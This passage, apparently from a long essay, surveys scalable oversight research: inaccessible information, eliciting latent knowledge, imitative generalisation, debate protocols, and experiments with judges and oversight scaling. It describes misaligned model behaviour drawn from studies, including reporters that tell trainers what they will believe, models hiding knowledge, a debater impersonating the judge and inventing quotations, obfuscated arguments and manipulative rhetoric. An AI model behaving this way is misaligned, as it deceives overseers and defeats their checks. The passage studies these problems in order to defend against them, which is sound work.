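He calls such knowledge *inaccessible information*. His main example is a model that predicts what a person named Alice will say next. Its developers can train and test the model by comparing its predictions with what Alice does say. To predict well, the model may form a detailed representation of what Alice is thinking. But nobody can observe Alice's thoughts to check a report of them, and a model trained to predict words would need extra machinery to turn its representation into statements a person can understand.

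On Christiano's definition, information is accessible if it meets one of two conditions:

- people can check it, using other accessible information where necessary, or
- the simplest model that provides some accessible information also reports it correctly.

Everything that people can reach by applying these conditions repeatedly is accessible, and the rest is inaccessible. The second condition is called transfer. For example, a model trained to forecast the next minute, hour and day may also forecast the next year correctly. This is more likely if the model simulates the physics, because the same simulation can run for longer. Christiano found this kind of transfer "dicey" and did not know whether long-range forecasts were accessible.

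Many practical questions that people can answer are closely related to ones they may not be able to answer. Anyone can read the balance on a bank statement, but it is harder to establish how much money the account holder really has. An engineer can wait to see whether a machine breaks tomorrow, but may not detect damage deep inside a component. A listener can know whether an argument is convincing without knowing whether it is correct.

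A commenter objected that transfer helps little if nobody can tell whether it has worked. Christiano replied that the weight of Neptune is accessible only if a model's answers give real evidence about it, so a model that answers "100 kg" doesn't qualify. But a developer who can't weigh Neptune can't tell a model that transfers correctly from one that doesn't, so the commenter thought even correct answers would remain suspect without some independent guarantee. This is a serious practical limit on the second condition, because an overseer needs a reason to trust an answer before acting on it.

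### The truthful model and the convincing one

Developers could still ask the model what Alice is thinking and reward answers that are consistent and plausible. To show what might go wrong, Christiano compares three models. M only predicts what Alice will say. M\* uses M's machinery to explain truthfully what Alice is thinking. The third, which he calls BAD, gives whichever answer will most please the person training it, whatever the question.

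Training can easily penalise M, because M neither explains Alice's thoughts nor makes up a good story about them. Separating M\* from BAD is much harder. The score for an answer can depend only on things the trainer can observe, so the score is itself accessible, and a capable model can learn to predict it. BAD gives the true answer when the trainer can check it, because that scores best, and otherwise gives whatever answer the trainer will believe. Suppose Alice is miserable but hides it well, and the trainer is sure that she is happy. M\* then loses points for answering "unhappy", while BAD gains points for answering "happy".

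BAD may also be easier to learn. It only has to replace one question with another, whereas M\* needs new machinery to translate the model's internal picture into words. A weak model would do poorly as BAD because it doesn't understand how the trainer judges answers. Christiano expected this disadvantage to disappear by the time models reached human level, so the problem should get worse as models improve.

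M\* might have one advantage, which is that reporting the truth directly could take less computation than BAD's process of working out what is true and then deciding what to say. Christiano hoped that training could exploit this difference, but he noted that preferring models that need less computation over simpler ones might make the method less competitive. A commenter doubted that the difference was large. A truthful model also has to choose which true things to mention, how precisely to state them and which caveats to add, which requires some idea of what the listener wants.

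### Judgements with only a track record

Flint (2020), in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Its scientists train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and the network accurately predicts later positions. The scientists also want it to produce an explanation of the law behind the motion. They don't know the law, so they can't check whether its explanations are true and can reward it only for making them short and plausible. The network may then learn to produce short, plausible explanations that are false.

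A commenter questioned whether the network would contain Newton's laws at all, because astronomers could predict positions in the sky long before Newton. This is a fair objection to the example, and it adds to the scientists' difficulty, since they would not know whether the network held any insight worth extracting.

Christiano was more concerned about intuitions than about scientific laws, which did not worry him much because they are usually very simple. Someone might have an intuition that Alice doesn't like you, that some piece of code will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards is more stable than another. If asked to defend such a judgement, they may be able to say little more than that similar judgements have usually been right.

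End-to-end training can build up any number of these intuitions, but an amplified overseer passes on only what appears in the questions and answers. If no person or assistant in the tree produces an intuition, it doesn't affect the answers the next model learns to copy, and further rounds don't add it. This is an obstruction in the sense Christiano used in his earlier work. He concluded that neither amplification nor debate was likely to be a scalable solution on its own.

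When a commenter asked for an example, Christiano described a system that advises people on which action would best help them flourish in the long term. The answer depends on which technologies are valuable, the political situation, and whether someone is manipulating the person asking. A model might judge these things well using internal features selected by trial and error. Its overseers could not check those judgements directly or rely on transfer to elicit them.

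He illustrated the harm with a company run entirely by A/B tests, which compare two versions of something on an easily measured quantity. It would use up everything it failed to measure. Its code would become unmaintainable, its customers would lose patience, and it would eventually be unable to hire. The comparison overstates the handicap of an amplified overseer, who can use ordinary human judgement about code and customers as well as measurements. The overseer would lack whatever the model's judgement adds to that. This might be small for a model of roughly human ability and very large for one trained on far more experience than any person has.

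The effect on competition is also uneven. To look after people's long-term interests, a system needs access to one particular quantity, how well things are really going for them, while a harmful system needs access only to *some* long-term goal that it can pursue by gaining influence.

Christiano did not think amplification was unusually vulnerable. He knew of no approach that made real progress on the problem, at least in theory, and he still considered iterated amplification by far the best concrete strategy to scale up. Rohin Shah was less sure that the knowledge would stay out of reach. He based his own hopes on what a human would say after thinking for a long time, which assumes that human reasoning still works when people extend it that far. If AI reasoning also still works when extended, Shah thought, the danger would come mainly from systems applying it to the wrong goals.

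An overseer meets Christiano's standard of *universality* if they know everything that a model C knows. Such an overseer would lose nothing in this way. As a rough test, an overseer falls short if someone who has already heard their opinion would still learn something from C's.

Suppose the overseer puts the chance of hidden damage in a machine part at 20%, while C's internal features amount to an estimate of 90%. If learning C's estimate would lead a reasonable person to raise the 20%, the overseer has missed something. If the overseer has already traced C's estimate to a faulty sensor, the estimate adds nothing and the overseer passes the test. Passing matters for safety as well as capability, because a model can act on information that its overseer lacks.

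### Notes that a person can use

One proposal for getting knowledge out of data in usable form is *learning the prior*, also called *imitative generalisation*. Suppose developers have a dataset D of past questions with known answers, and want to answer a new set of questions, D\*, about the coming years. They would ordinarily fit a neural network to D and apply it to D\*. But many networks fit D equally well, and training selects one by criteria, such as small parameters, that have little to do with what a careful person would conclude from the data. The choice of network matters most where the new questions differ from the old ones.

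Christiano proposed searching for a set of background notes, *z*, that would have let a person predict the past answers. The person supplies two kinds of judgement. Prior(*z*) is how likely the notes seem before anyone looks at the data, and P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is how likely an answer seems to someone who takes the notes as true. The search looks for the notes that maximise

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

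where the sum runs over all the examples in D. The first term counts against far-fetched notes, and the second rewards notes that fit the data.

For instance, suppose one set of notes contains a familiar rule of thumb. The person gives it a prior probability of 1 in 10, and would use it to assign a probability of 0.6 to each correct answer. Another set contains a surprising theory with a prior of 1 in 1,000, but with it the person would assign each correct answer a probability of 0.8. After ten past questions, the rule of thumb is still more than five times as probable as the theory, but after twenty, the theory is about three times as probable as the rule. More data can therefore justify notes that looked unlikely at first, as it would for a careful human reader.

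Nobody can make these judgements for billions of examples, so a network, *f*, learns to imitate the person's predictions from *x* and *z*. It trains on questions from both D and D\*, and the person, not *f*, generalises from the past to the future by working out what the notes imply for each question. Training rewards *f* for agreeing with the person, not for predicting the data better than the person would, so anything learned from D has to pass through the notes.

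A few pages with the laws of motion and some measurements might be enough for the planets. Other subjects would need far more. Christiano suggested that *z* could be a whole library, which the person would use with the help of amplification or debate. Two AI debaters could argue about what the library implies for a question and quote short passages from it, so the person would never have to understand most of the books. If *z* were trillions of words long, another model could produce any part of it on request. He thought plain text would probably be unworkable at that size, and preferred a nested structure in which slightly simpler objects explain each complex one, down to something a person can read.

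Replying later to a commenter, Christiano was less optimistic. To compete with an unrestricted network, the notes have to contain everything useful that the network learned from D. He expected such notes to be roughly as large as the network's parameters and to "look quite a lot like the weights of a neural network". He no longer relied on a much smaller model to compress an enormous *z*, and focused on a simpler case where the human has plenty of time to study the notes. He also acknowledged that the method might only restate the original problem. That seems right for intuitions about code or towers of cards, because if the only adequate notes are millions of numbers, they are no easier to understand than the network.

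Another objection was that the method could miss rare failures. Suppose *f* trains on N human answers and then answers 10N new questions from the same pool. A model that gave a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) would have about a 90% chance of giving none during training, and would then be expected to give one in use. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only good average behaviour. He thought it still helped, because developers would not otherwise know which answers were good, and it would leave them with the more familiar problem of making a model reliable.

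### Asking the model what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it already knows. In a paper of the same name, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm that searches for actions leading to footage people like. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looked fine while something terrible happened. The predictor may well represent the tampering internally, since it has to predict the resulting footage.

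In the standard example, a camera films a diamond on a pedestal. A second model, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers want a *direct translator*, which answers according to what the predictor's internal state encodes about the scene, but they may get a *human simulator*, which answers as a person would after watching the footage. If a thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". Both give the same answer on every example that people can label correctly, so the labels alone don't favour the translator. The translator corresponds to M\* and the simulator to BAD.

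Christiano's non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), held a contest for solutions in early 2022. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* records 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in all. ARC judged each proposal by looking for a counterexample, a conceivable situation in which training would still favour a bad reporter. It found one for every main family of proposals:

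- **Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state.** The simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, so this should expose it. However, it could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and pick any story that fits the footage.
- **Reward answers that help another AI with some task.** A reporter could pass hidden information to the other AI through its choice of words, while giving false answers.
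- **Penalise large changes in the answers when the predictor's state changes only slightly.** If the predictor represents the world in sentences, inserting "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning.
- **Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors.** The predictor might begin to use a new way of representing the world. Translating it could require a whole new piece of machinery, and simulating the human might be easier to learn.

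Many entrants proposed giving the overseer AI assistants, the suggestion closest to amplification. ARC answered that its human simulator was already meant to include such assistants. If an amplified overseer supplies the labels, a reporter can learn to predict what that overseer would believe. It would then be right about everything the overseer can discover but wrong about any tampering the overseer would miss. ARC allowed that such a simulator might be too slow or too complicated for training to find, or might even be right about everything, but thought that showing either would take a new argument. Amplification therefore makes the two reporters differ on fewer questions, but would eliminate the difference only if the overseer were universal.

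These counterexamples rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and some of the later ones needed assumptions that ARC considered substantial. They show that no proposal in the contest was guaranteed to work, but it would take experiments to find out how often real training would produce a human simulator.

### What researchers have recovered so far

Language models often contain knowledge that does not appear in their answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work that used linear probes, simple formulas applied to a network's internal activity, to recover correct answers from models whose outputs were wrong. *MechELK* (2026) presents a method that locates the parts of a network that seem to carry a fact, checks whether those parts affect the network's behaviour, and adjusts the network's activity to bring the fact out. The method identified latent knowledge in 78.3%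 of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.

Models can also conceal knowledge while using it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a particular piece of knowledge but deny having it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers then tested which techniques helped another AI system guess the secret. The best ones supplied the opening words of a reply and let the trained model continue, which often made it reveal what it had denied.

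These results are encouraging for knowledge that somebody can state in a sentence. In the experiments on secrets, the researchers had put the secret in the model themselves, and deciding that a model's answer is wrong requires knowing the right one. Inaccessible information is harder because researchers may have no correct answer to compare with, and perhaps no sentence can express it. A probe that performs well on checkable questions could be tracking the truth or what people believe to be true, and its performance on those questions doesn't show which.

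*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) describes a different method, which trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality and tells the model which quality applies. When using the model, developers ask it to behave as it would for an ideal evaluator. During its contest, ARC had considered a similar method that labels each training judgement with a value *n* for the quality of the overseer who made it. ARC worried that the model would learn how the judgements in its data depend on *n*, and behave badly when given a value that no real overseer could have produced. Developers could partly test for this by keeping their best evaluators out of training and comparing the model's behaviour with those evaluators' judgements, but they have no ideal evaluator to compare it with.

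ARC's theoretical work now concentrates on explaining how neural networks produce their outputs. *Returning to ARC*, by its executive director, describes the plan as using these mechanistic explanations to detect and correct misalignment. In the diamond example, the predictor usually expects footage of a diamond because the diamond is there. If it expected the same footage for some other reason, such a method could raise an alarm without anyone having to translate the predictor's whole state into words.

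A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described its conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 as the fastest since at least 2022, though much of that work was still on basic estimation problems. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that an explanation of limited size has to cover any scheming by the model, even when the scheming contributes nothing to its performance, without wasting space on countless other details that don't affect performance. A commenter who had since returned to ARC wrote that most of the questions it raises had much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025, though the answers were not necessarily more comforting.

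### Is some loss of performance unavoidable?

Flint thought the underlying mistake was to search for a model that scores well and judge it only by its outputs. Engineers design aeroplanes and microwave ovens from principles they understand, and he wanted AI researchers to rely more on design too. Christiano agreed that the success of design elsewhere was a reason for hope, but replied that search was badly outperforming design in AI. He thought the gap might narrow if AI systems did the designing. Another commenter, who worked on readable, hand-written learning algorithms, doubted that design would solve this problem. Developers may fully understand such a system when they first run it, but after it reads a book, it contains knowledge that nobody put there.

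A reviewer of Christiano's essay went further and argued that some trade-off between safety and performance is probably inherent. A system designed to maximise paperclips can use all its information to reason directly about paperclips, while a system trained by imitative amplification pursues human goals indirectly, by working out what a human would come up with after thinking about the problem. Even if nothing goes wrong with this proxy, the extra step reduces performance. Christiano seemed to hope that a way of unlocking inaccessible information would remove this penalty. The reviewer expected any such method either to create a new opening for attacks or to reduce performance further.

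The first half of this argument is convincing for pure imitation, since a system that copies human answers can use other information only to predict those answers better. It applies less clearly to an overseer with a direct translator, who could use the model's own knowledge and whose only extra work would be the translation. That work could be small. The reviewer did not prove that it must be large or that a translator must make a new kind of attack possible. ARC's long list of counterexamples is at most suggestive, because ARC was deliberately searching for the worst case.

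The reviewer's own plan allowed for the penalty. It called for a period in which people have superhuman AI systems that share their goals, nobody has yet deployed a dangerous rival, and the safe systems can help build defences. Under that plan, an amplified system could be weaker than the best unrestricted one and still be useful, provided its developers had enough of a lead to finish the defences first.

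## Does the ceiling move if the amplified human judges answers instead of supplying them?

An amplified human who can't put a piece of knowledge into words may still recognise a good answer. Some schemes therefore have a model propose answers and the amplified human score them, then train the model with reinforcement learning to give high-scoring answers more often.

Suppose a model planning bus timetables finds an excellent one in one attempt out of a thousand, and nobody in the tree would have thought of it. Training the model to imitate the amplified human would make it less likely to produce that timetable. If the amplified human instead judges the model's answers and can see that the timetable is excellent, they reward it, and the model learns to produce more like it. The ceiling moves from the best answer the amplified human can write to the best one they can reliably recognise. How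 much higher that is depends on how much easier judging is than producing, and on whether the judge can still recognise good answers when training pushes the model to impress the judge.

### Three kinds of judge

*Approval-based amplification* stays closest to the original loop. The human still consults copies of the model, but uses their help to rate the model's answer instead of writing one. Hubinger shows that repeating this leads not to HCH but to a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model tries to win the approval of a person whom an earlier model is helping. These models could contribute ideas and arguments that no human would have produced. Developers might recover HCH by having people rate each answer by how close it is to what they would have said, but then the model would have no reason to offer anything new.

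DeepMind researchers proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which a person judges whole tasks. An agent learns from a reward model, as a chatbot does in reinforcement learning from human feedback, but other agents trained in the same way help the person give feedback. For the transit system, these helpers might forecast passenger numbers and construction costs so that the person could rate a complete plan. Because the reward covers a long series of actions, an agent can learn that an expensive early step is worth taking for its later benefits. It would not learn this from approval of single answers. Hubinger warns that if the agents in the tree have different goals for the final outcome, they may compete for control of the tree, making the system less safe and less capable.

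In *debate*, the judge gets help from models that argue against each other. Beth Barnes, a researcher who worked on debate at OpenAI, compared it with amplification in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), using the example of choosing a travel destination. In debate, two models each propose a destination and criticise the other's, whereas in amplification a person passes parts of the problem to a model.

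Hubinger describes debate with cross-examination, in which Bob can question a copy of Alice from an earlier point. If Alice has used an ambiguous word, the earlier copy has to say which meaning she intended without knowing which would later help her. Christiano and Irving expected debate and amplification to either both work or both fail.

Judging may also reduce the human effort needed for training, since people usually find it easier to evaluate an answer than to write one. Hubinger expects human approval to provide a richer signal than a simple measure of the distance between two answers, though he notes that a powerful language model could make that measure more informative.

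A model can't learn from good answers it never produces. If a puzzle has 100 switches and only one combination of settings meets all the conditions, a person can quickly check a proposed combination. But a model guessing at random would find the right one about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so it would almost certainly never earn a reward. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues more generally that research on oversight should concentrate on what a model can learn. Theorems about debate mostly describe which answers a judge can certify once somebody has found them.

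### Adding a reward from outside

Hubinger describes two proposals that add ordinary reinforcement learning to imitative amplification. In *amplification with an auxiliary RL objective*, the model still learns to imitate the amplified human, but it also earns a reward when the human performs well in some environment by using its answers. The human might run a simulated railway on the model's advice, for example, and the model would earn more when the trains ran on time. Leaving out a further penalty for dangerous behaviour, training minimises something like

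λ × (distance from the amplified human's answers) − (1 − λ) × (reward)

where λ is between 0 and 1. If developers raise λ to 1 as training proceeds, the reward can speed up learning, particularly on long tasks where it is hard to tell which action made the difference. The process still ends at HCH, so the finished model has the same performance limit as under pure imitation. If they lower λ to 0, HCH no longer limits the model, but the final behaviour is whatever the environment rewards most. They could also maximise the reward while keeping the model within a fixed distance of HCH. Hubinger thought this might make the model perform better or worse than reinforcement learning alone, depending on whether staying close to human answers helped with the task.

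The other proposal, *amplification alongside RL*, trains two models. An agent learns to earn the reward, while a question-answering model learns to tell the human whatever the human needs to predict the agent's actions. If this succeeds, the human with the question-answerer can match the agent's performance, and developers discard the agent. Hubinger thought this could be much more competitive to train than other forms of amplification, because the agent can learn almost as freely as any other. But it requires training two models, and explaining the agent may be difficult. A deceptive agent could also do harm before developers discard it.

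If imitation determines the final result, both proposals use reinforcement learning to reach HCH more efficiently. Developers who want to go beyond HCH have to relax the imitation requirement, but they relied on that requirement to know where training would end.

### Answers that only look right

When a human's approval is the reward, a model can earn it by giving a better answer or by making a bad one more convincing. Some bad ideas fail as soon as somebody tries them, so developers would notice. Hubinger points out that if the failure takes a long time to appear, approval-based training may look more capable than it is.

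Imitation may not avoid this problem entirely. One researcher, replying to Hubinger, doubted that people in the tree could solve many hard problems without searching for answers they would approve of. For example, to find better ways of splitting problems than people already use, they might have to generate many candidates and choose the most convincing. He preferred to use approval only where imitation didn't work.

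Debate is meant to solve the problem by rewarding a debater for exposing the flaw. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests with human debaters and judges. They changed the rules to stop several tricks, but found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. Alice claims that 8,051, which is 83 × 97, is prime. This would follow if no number from 2 to 89 divided it. She splits these 88 numbers into eight ranges of 11 and claims that each contains no factor. Seven of these claims are true, but the one about 79 to 89 is false.

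Bob can show that Alice is wrong without finding the factor. If 8,051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by it would leave a remainder of 1, but the remainder is 2,274. But the rules of the debate require Bob to choose a range, and the remainder doesn't show which range contains the factor. If he guesses at each stage, he reaches 83 in one debate out of 88 on average. In the rest, the judge sees Alice make a true claim about a single number.

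A computer can factor 8,051 instantly, but no publicly known method would find a factor of a suitable 600-digit number in a practical amount of time. The remainder test would still work on such a number, so both debaters could know that Alice's argument contained an error without being able to find it.

In this case, the judge could accept the remainder as a separate argument. In many disputes there is no such shortcut, and Bob can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge can't simply reward that, because a dishonest Bob could say it about any long, correct argument. If the judge trusts long arguments whose flaws nobody can find, the model learns to obfuscate, but if the judge rejects them all, the model gets no credit for anything that takes a long argument to establish.

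Barnes and Christiano had no solution and thought the problem might be an important limitation of amplification as well as debate. If no copy of the person in the tree can find the flaw, the copies face the same difficulty as Bob.

### Betting on the steps

In *prover-estimator debate*, the protocol Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still divides her argument into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she has the direction right, she earns a reward that grows with Bob's error. Human judgement settles the last small claim.

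Obfuscation gains Alice very little in the example because she, like Bob, doesn't know where the factor is. Bob can say that exactly one of the eight claims is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them, so each claim has a 7/8 chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true claim, on which Bob's figure is wrong by only 1/8. With a much larger number, she could divide that claim's range into eight again, and his error would shrink to at most 1/64.

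The main theorem has two parts. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob, using only moderately more computation than she does, can hold her average reward close to a limit that depends on how often her answers are correct. If Alice is honest, she can secure a positive reward against any Bob, provided that she can answer every subclaim in her argument and the argument is *stable*.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to remove the majority. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being flawed and the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. A proof with eight essential steps fails if any step is wrong. If exactly one step is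 wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of the eight, each step has a 1/8 chance of being wrong and the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is 8.

For an argument with *d* levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an expected reward of at least

1 / ρᵈ⁺¹

With two levels, this is 1/64 for the drug studies and 1/512 for the proof. Bob must estimate accurately enough to detect a reward this small, and the bound on his computation grows with the square of the accuracy required. Other things being equal, the proof would need 64 times as much computation as the drug studies.

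The protocol rejects a correct argument that has no stable version, because it can't distinguish the argument from a dishonest one with the same structure. This makes the protocol safer but lowers its ceiling. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this by saying that people should distrust conclusions that depend very precisely on many uncertain judgements. That is reasonable for medical or legal evidence, but rejecting such arguments is a bigger drawback in areas such as engineering, where one wrong component can make a whole design fail and the argument for the design has to be equally delicate.

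The requirement that Alice can answer every subclaim also excludes intuitions she can't break into claims she knows to be true. One researcher admired the mathematics but thought the result should not change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Three of the authors also found and corrected a faulty definition of stability in an earlier version of the theorem.

The proof treats human judgement as a function that returns one fixed answer to each question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which develops another protocol, does the same. But real judges have prior beliefs and can be swayed by good rhetoric.

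### Debates before human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

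Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. Weighted group votes were the most accurate, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. Adding an opposing adviser helped, but after a debate a single judge was still wrong more than 40% of the time on questions where guessing would be right half the time.

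Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges discuss their answers. In panels of similar judges, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. This is a bad sign for a tree made of copies of one person, since the copies would be similar judges.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one side argues manipulatively. They generated 68 debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of them, one side used extra length, professional jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the evidence to influence the judge. Among 369 participants, these techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence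 interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show which techniques worked.

The researchers kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so the result probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric. But training would also select for persuasive arguments, and far more intensively. An honest debater could learn the same techniques, which might cancel some of the effect, but the debate would then reward both sides for rhetoric.

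### Training a model against a weaker judge

Google DeepMind's work on amplified oversight has since moved from helping people check facts to training models through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judging its solutions. In one version of the training, the judge saw only the solution, which the model wrote in the role of Alice. In the debate version, the judge also saw a critique that the same model wrote in the role of Bob. Bob received more reward when Alice received less. The judge never changed, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results and to train a comparison model.

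| Method | Accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| The judge solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Training on the judge's verdicts alone | 72.6% at its peak |
| Training on the judge's verdicts after a critique | 74.7% at its peak |
| Training on the correct answers | 77.3% at its peak |

A model trained to copy the judge's solutions would probably have stayed near 66.7%. Both judged models exceeded that, which is direct evidence that judging can take a model beyond what its overseer can do. The model started with greater potential than the judge, though its initial accuracy was slightly lower. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on verdicts alone and training on the correct answers. The remaining 2.6 points are one measure of the accuracy lost to imperfect judging, compared with end-to-end training.

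Without Bob, the gains did not last. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and 30% of the way through training she did so in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who have no correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training.

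Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, he wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues limited him to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge, he invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply restored much of the lost accuracy. When the researchers gave Bob the correct verdicts in another test, he learned to recognise wrong solutions but improved only slowly at convincing the judge of the truth. The judge's ability to follow an explanation was therefore still a limit even when the critic knew the answer. The word limits may make this worse for subtle errors, which can take more than 150 words to explain.

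Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic improves a judge's verdicts. They tested five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge, without training any of them, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In three pairs, adding a critic raised this score by about 7 to 16 points over the score when the judge heard only the model that had proposed the answer. In the other two pairs, the critic made no significant difference.

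The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Where the critic helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers. This is especially useful in training, where accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for flawed reasoning. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, although Kenton and colleagues found a reply useful when their judge was weak and both debaters were learning.

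Carro and colleagues found mixed results with AI judges too. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. So it would be risky to assume that debate will help an AI judge because it helps people. None of these experiments trained a model on the verdicts of human judges, which the original proposal requires.

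### Wider gaps between judge and model

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the overseen model becomes stronger than the overseer. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it, and rated each model in both roles. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. An overseer rated G beats an opponent rated H with probability

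1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so a player whose rating in the game is 400 points lower wins about one time in eleven. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by users' preferences on the website Chatbot Arena.

They also calculated what would happen if developers crossed a large gap in several steps, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one. This resembles iterated amplification, and it works only if every step succeeds. If each of four steps has a 90% chance of success, all four succeed only 66% of the time. Adding steps can still help because it makes each gap smaller, but in games that favoured the overseen model, a single step was usually best.

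With the best number of steps and a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for finding the hidden villain in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting deliberately inserted flaws in code, and 9.4% for preventing a simulated escape. A debate judge who guesses is right half the time, so debate's lead is misleading.

The trend in debate was more encouraging. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. On another set, neither the judge's capability nor the debater's made much difference. Engels and colleagues told the models to behave adversarially instead of training them to, and those models are now well behind the best. Training can teach a debater tricks that it does not use when merely asked to win, as with Kenton and colleagues' Bob.

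### The supply of human judgement

Debaters learn through self-play, as the successful Go programs did, but Hubinger notes that needing a human judge greatly reduces the training data. Developers could train a model to predict the judge's verdicts, but the debaters might then learn to exploit the predictor. Theoretical work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on how few bits a judge has to read offers some hope, although a judge may need much longer to understand what 43 bits imply than to read them.

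Software companies already have more AI output than people can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to about 84%. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The company kept up mostly by bypassing human reviewers. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the lost reviews may have mattered little for ordinary code. But reversals would not reveal flaws that nobody had noticed.

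*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports a weaker version of this pattern in AI developers' open-source projects. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. This gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor had submitted, so it may mostly reflect who uses AI. Among contributors classed as operating fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

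One response is to send people only the questions on which their judgment adds most. Jain and colleagues took this approach in their fact-checking study. On the 280 sentences sent to people, unassisted majority votes were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using those votes raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. But the best form of assistance changed as the raters gained practice. Showing them only evidence stopped helping, and more directive help made their judgments worse. Developers would have to keep measuring where people still judge better than the model, and a stronger model may leave fewer such questions.

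## What happened when people and models worked in small separate pieces?

An amplified human writes or judges answers with the help of assistants who each handle a small part of the task. The case against this approach rested mostly on imagined examples, such as the one-day workers writing a textbook, and on comparisons with companies. Since 2018, researchers have also tested it, first with people and then with language models. Their results mean different things depending on who chose how to split the task. A person who supplied a good split had already done some of the hardest thinking before the experiment began. If a model learned to split tasks by trial and error, the split may work without anyone understanding why.

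### Ten minutes per programmer

From September to November 2018, Ought had people write programs in relay. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared page of notes to someone who had not seen them before. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require some mathematics and a working program. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The 103 volunteer programmers worked for 48 hours in total, starting 40 problems and solving four.

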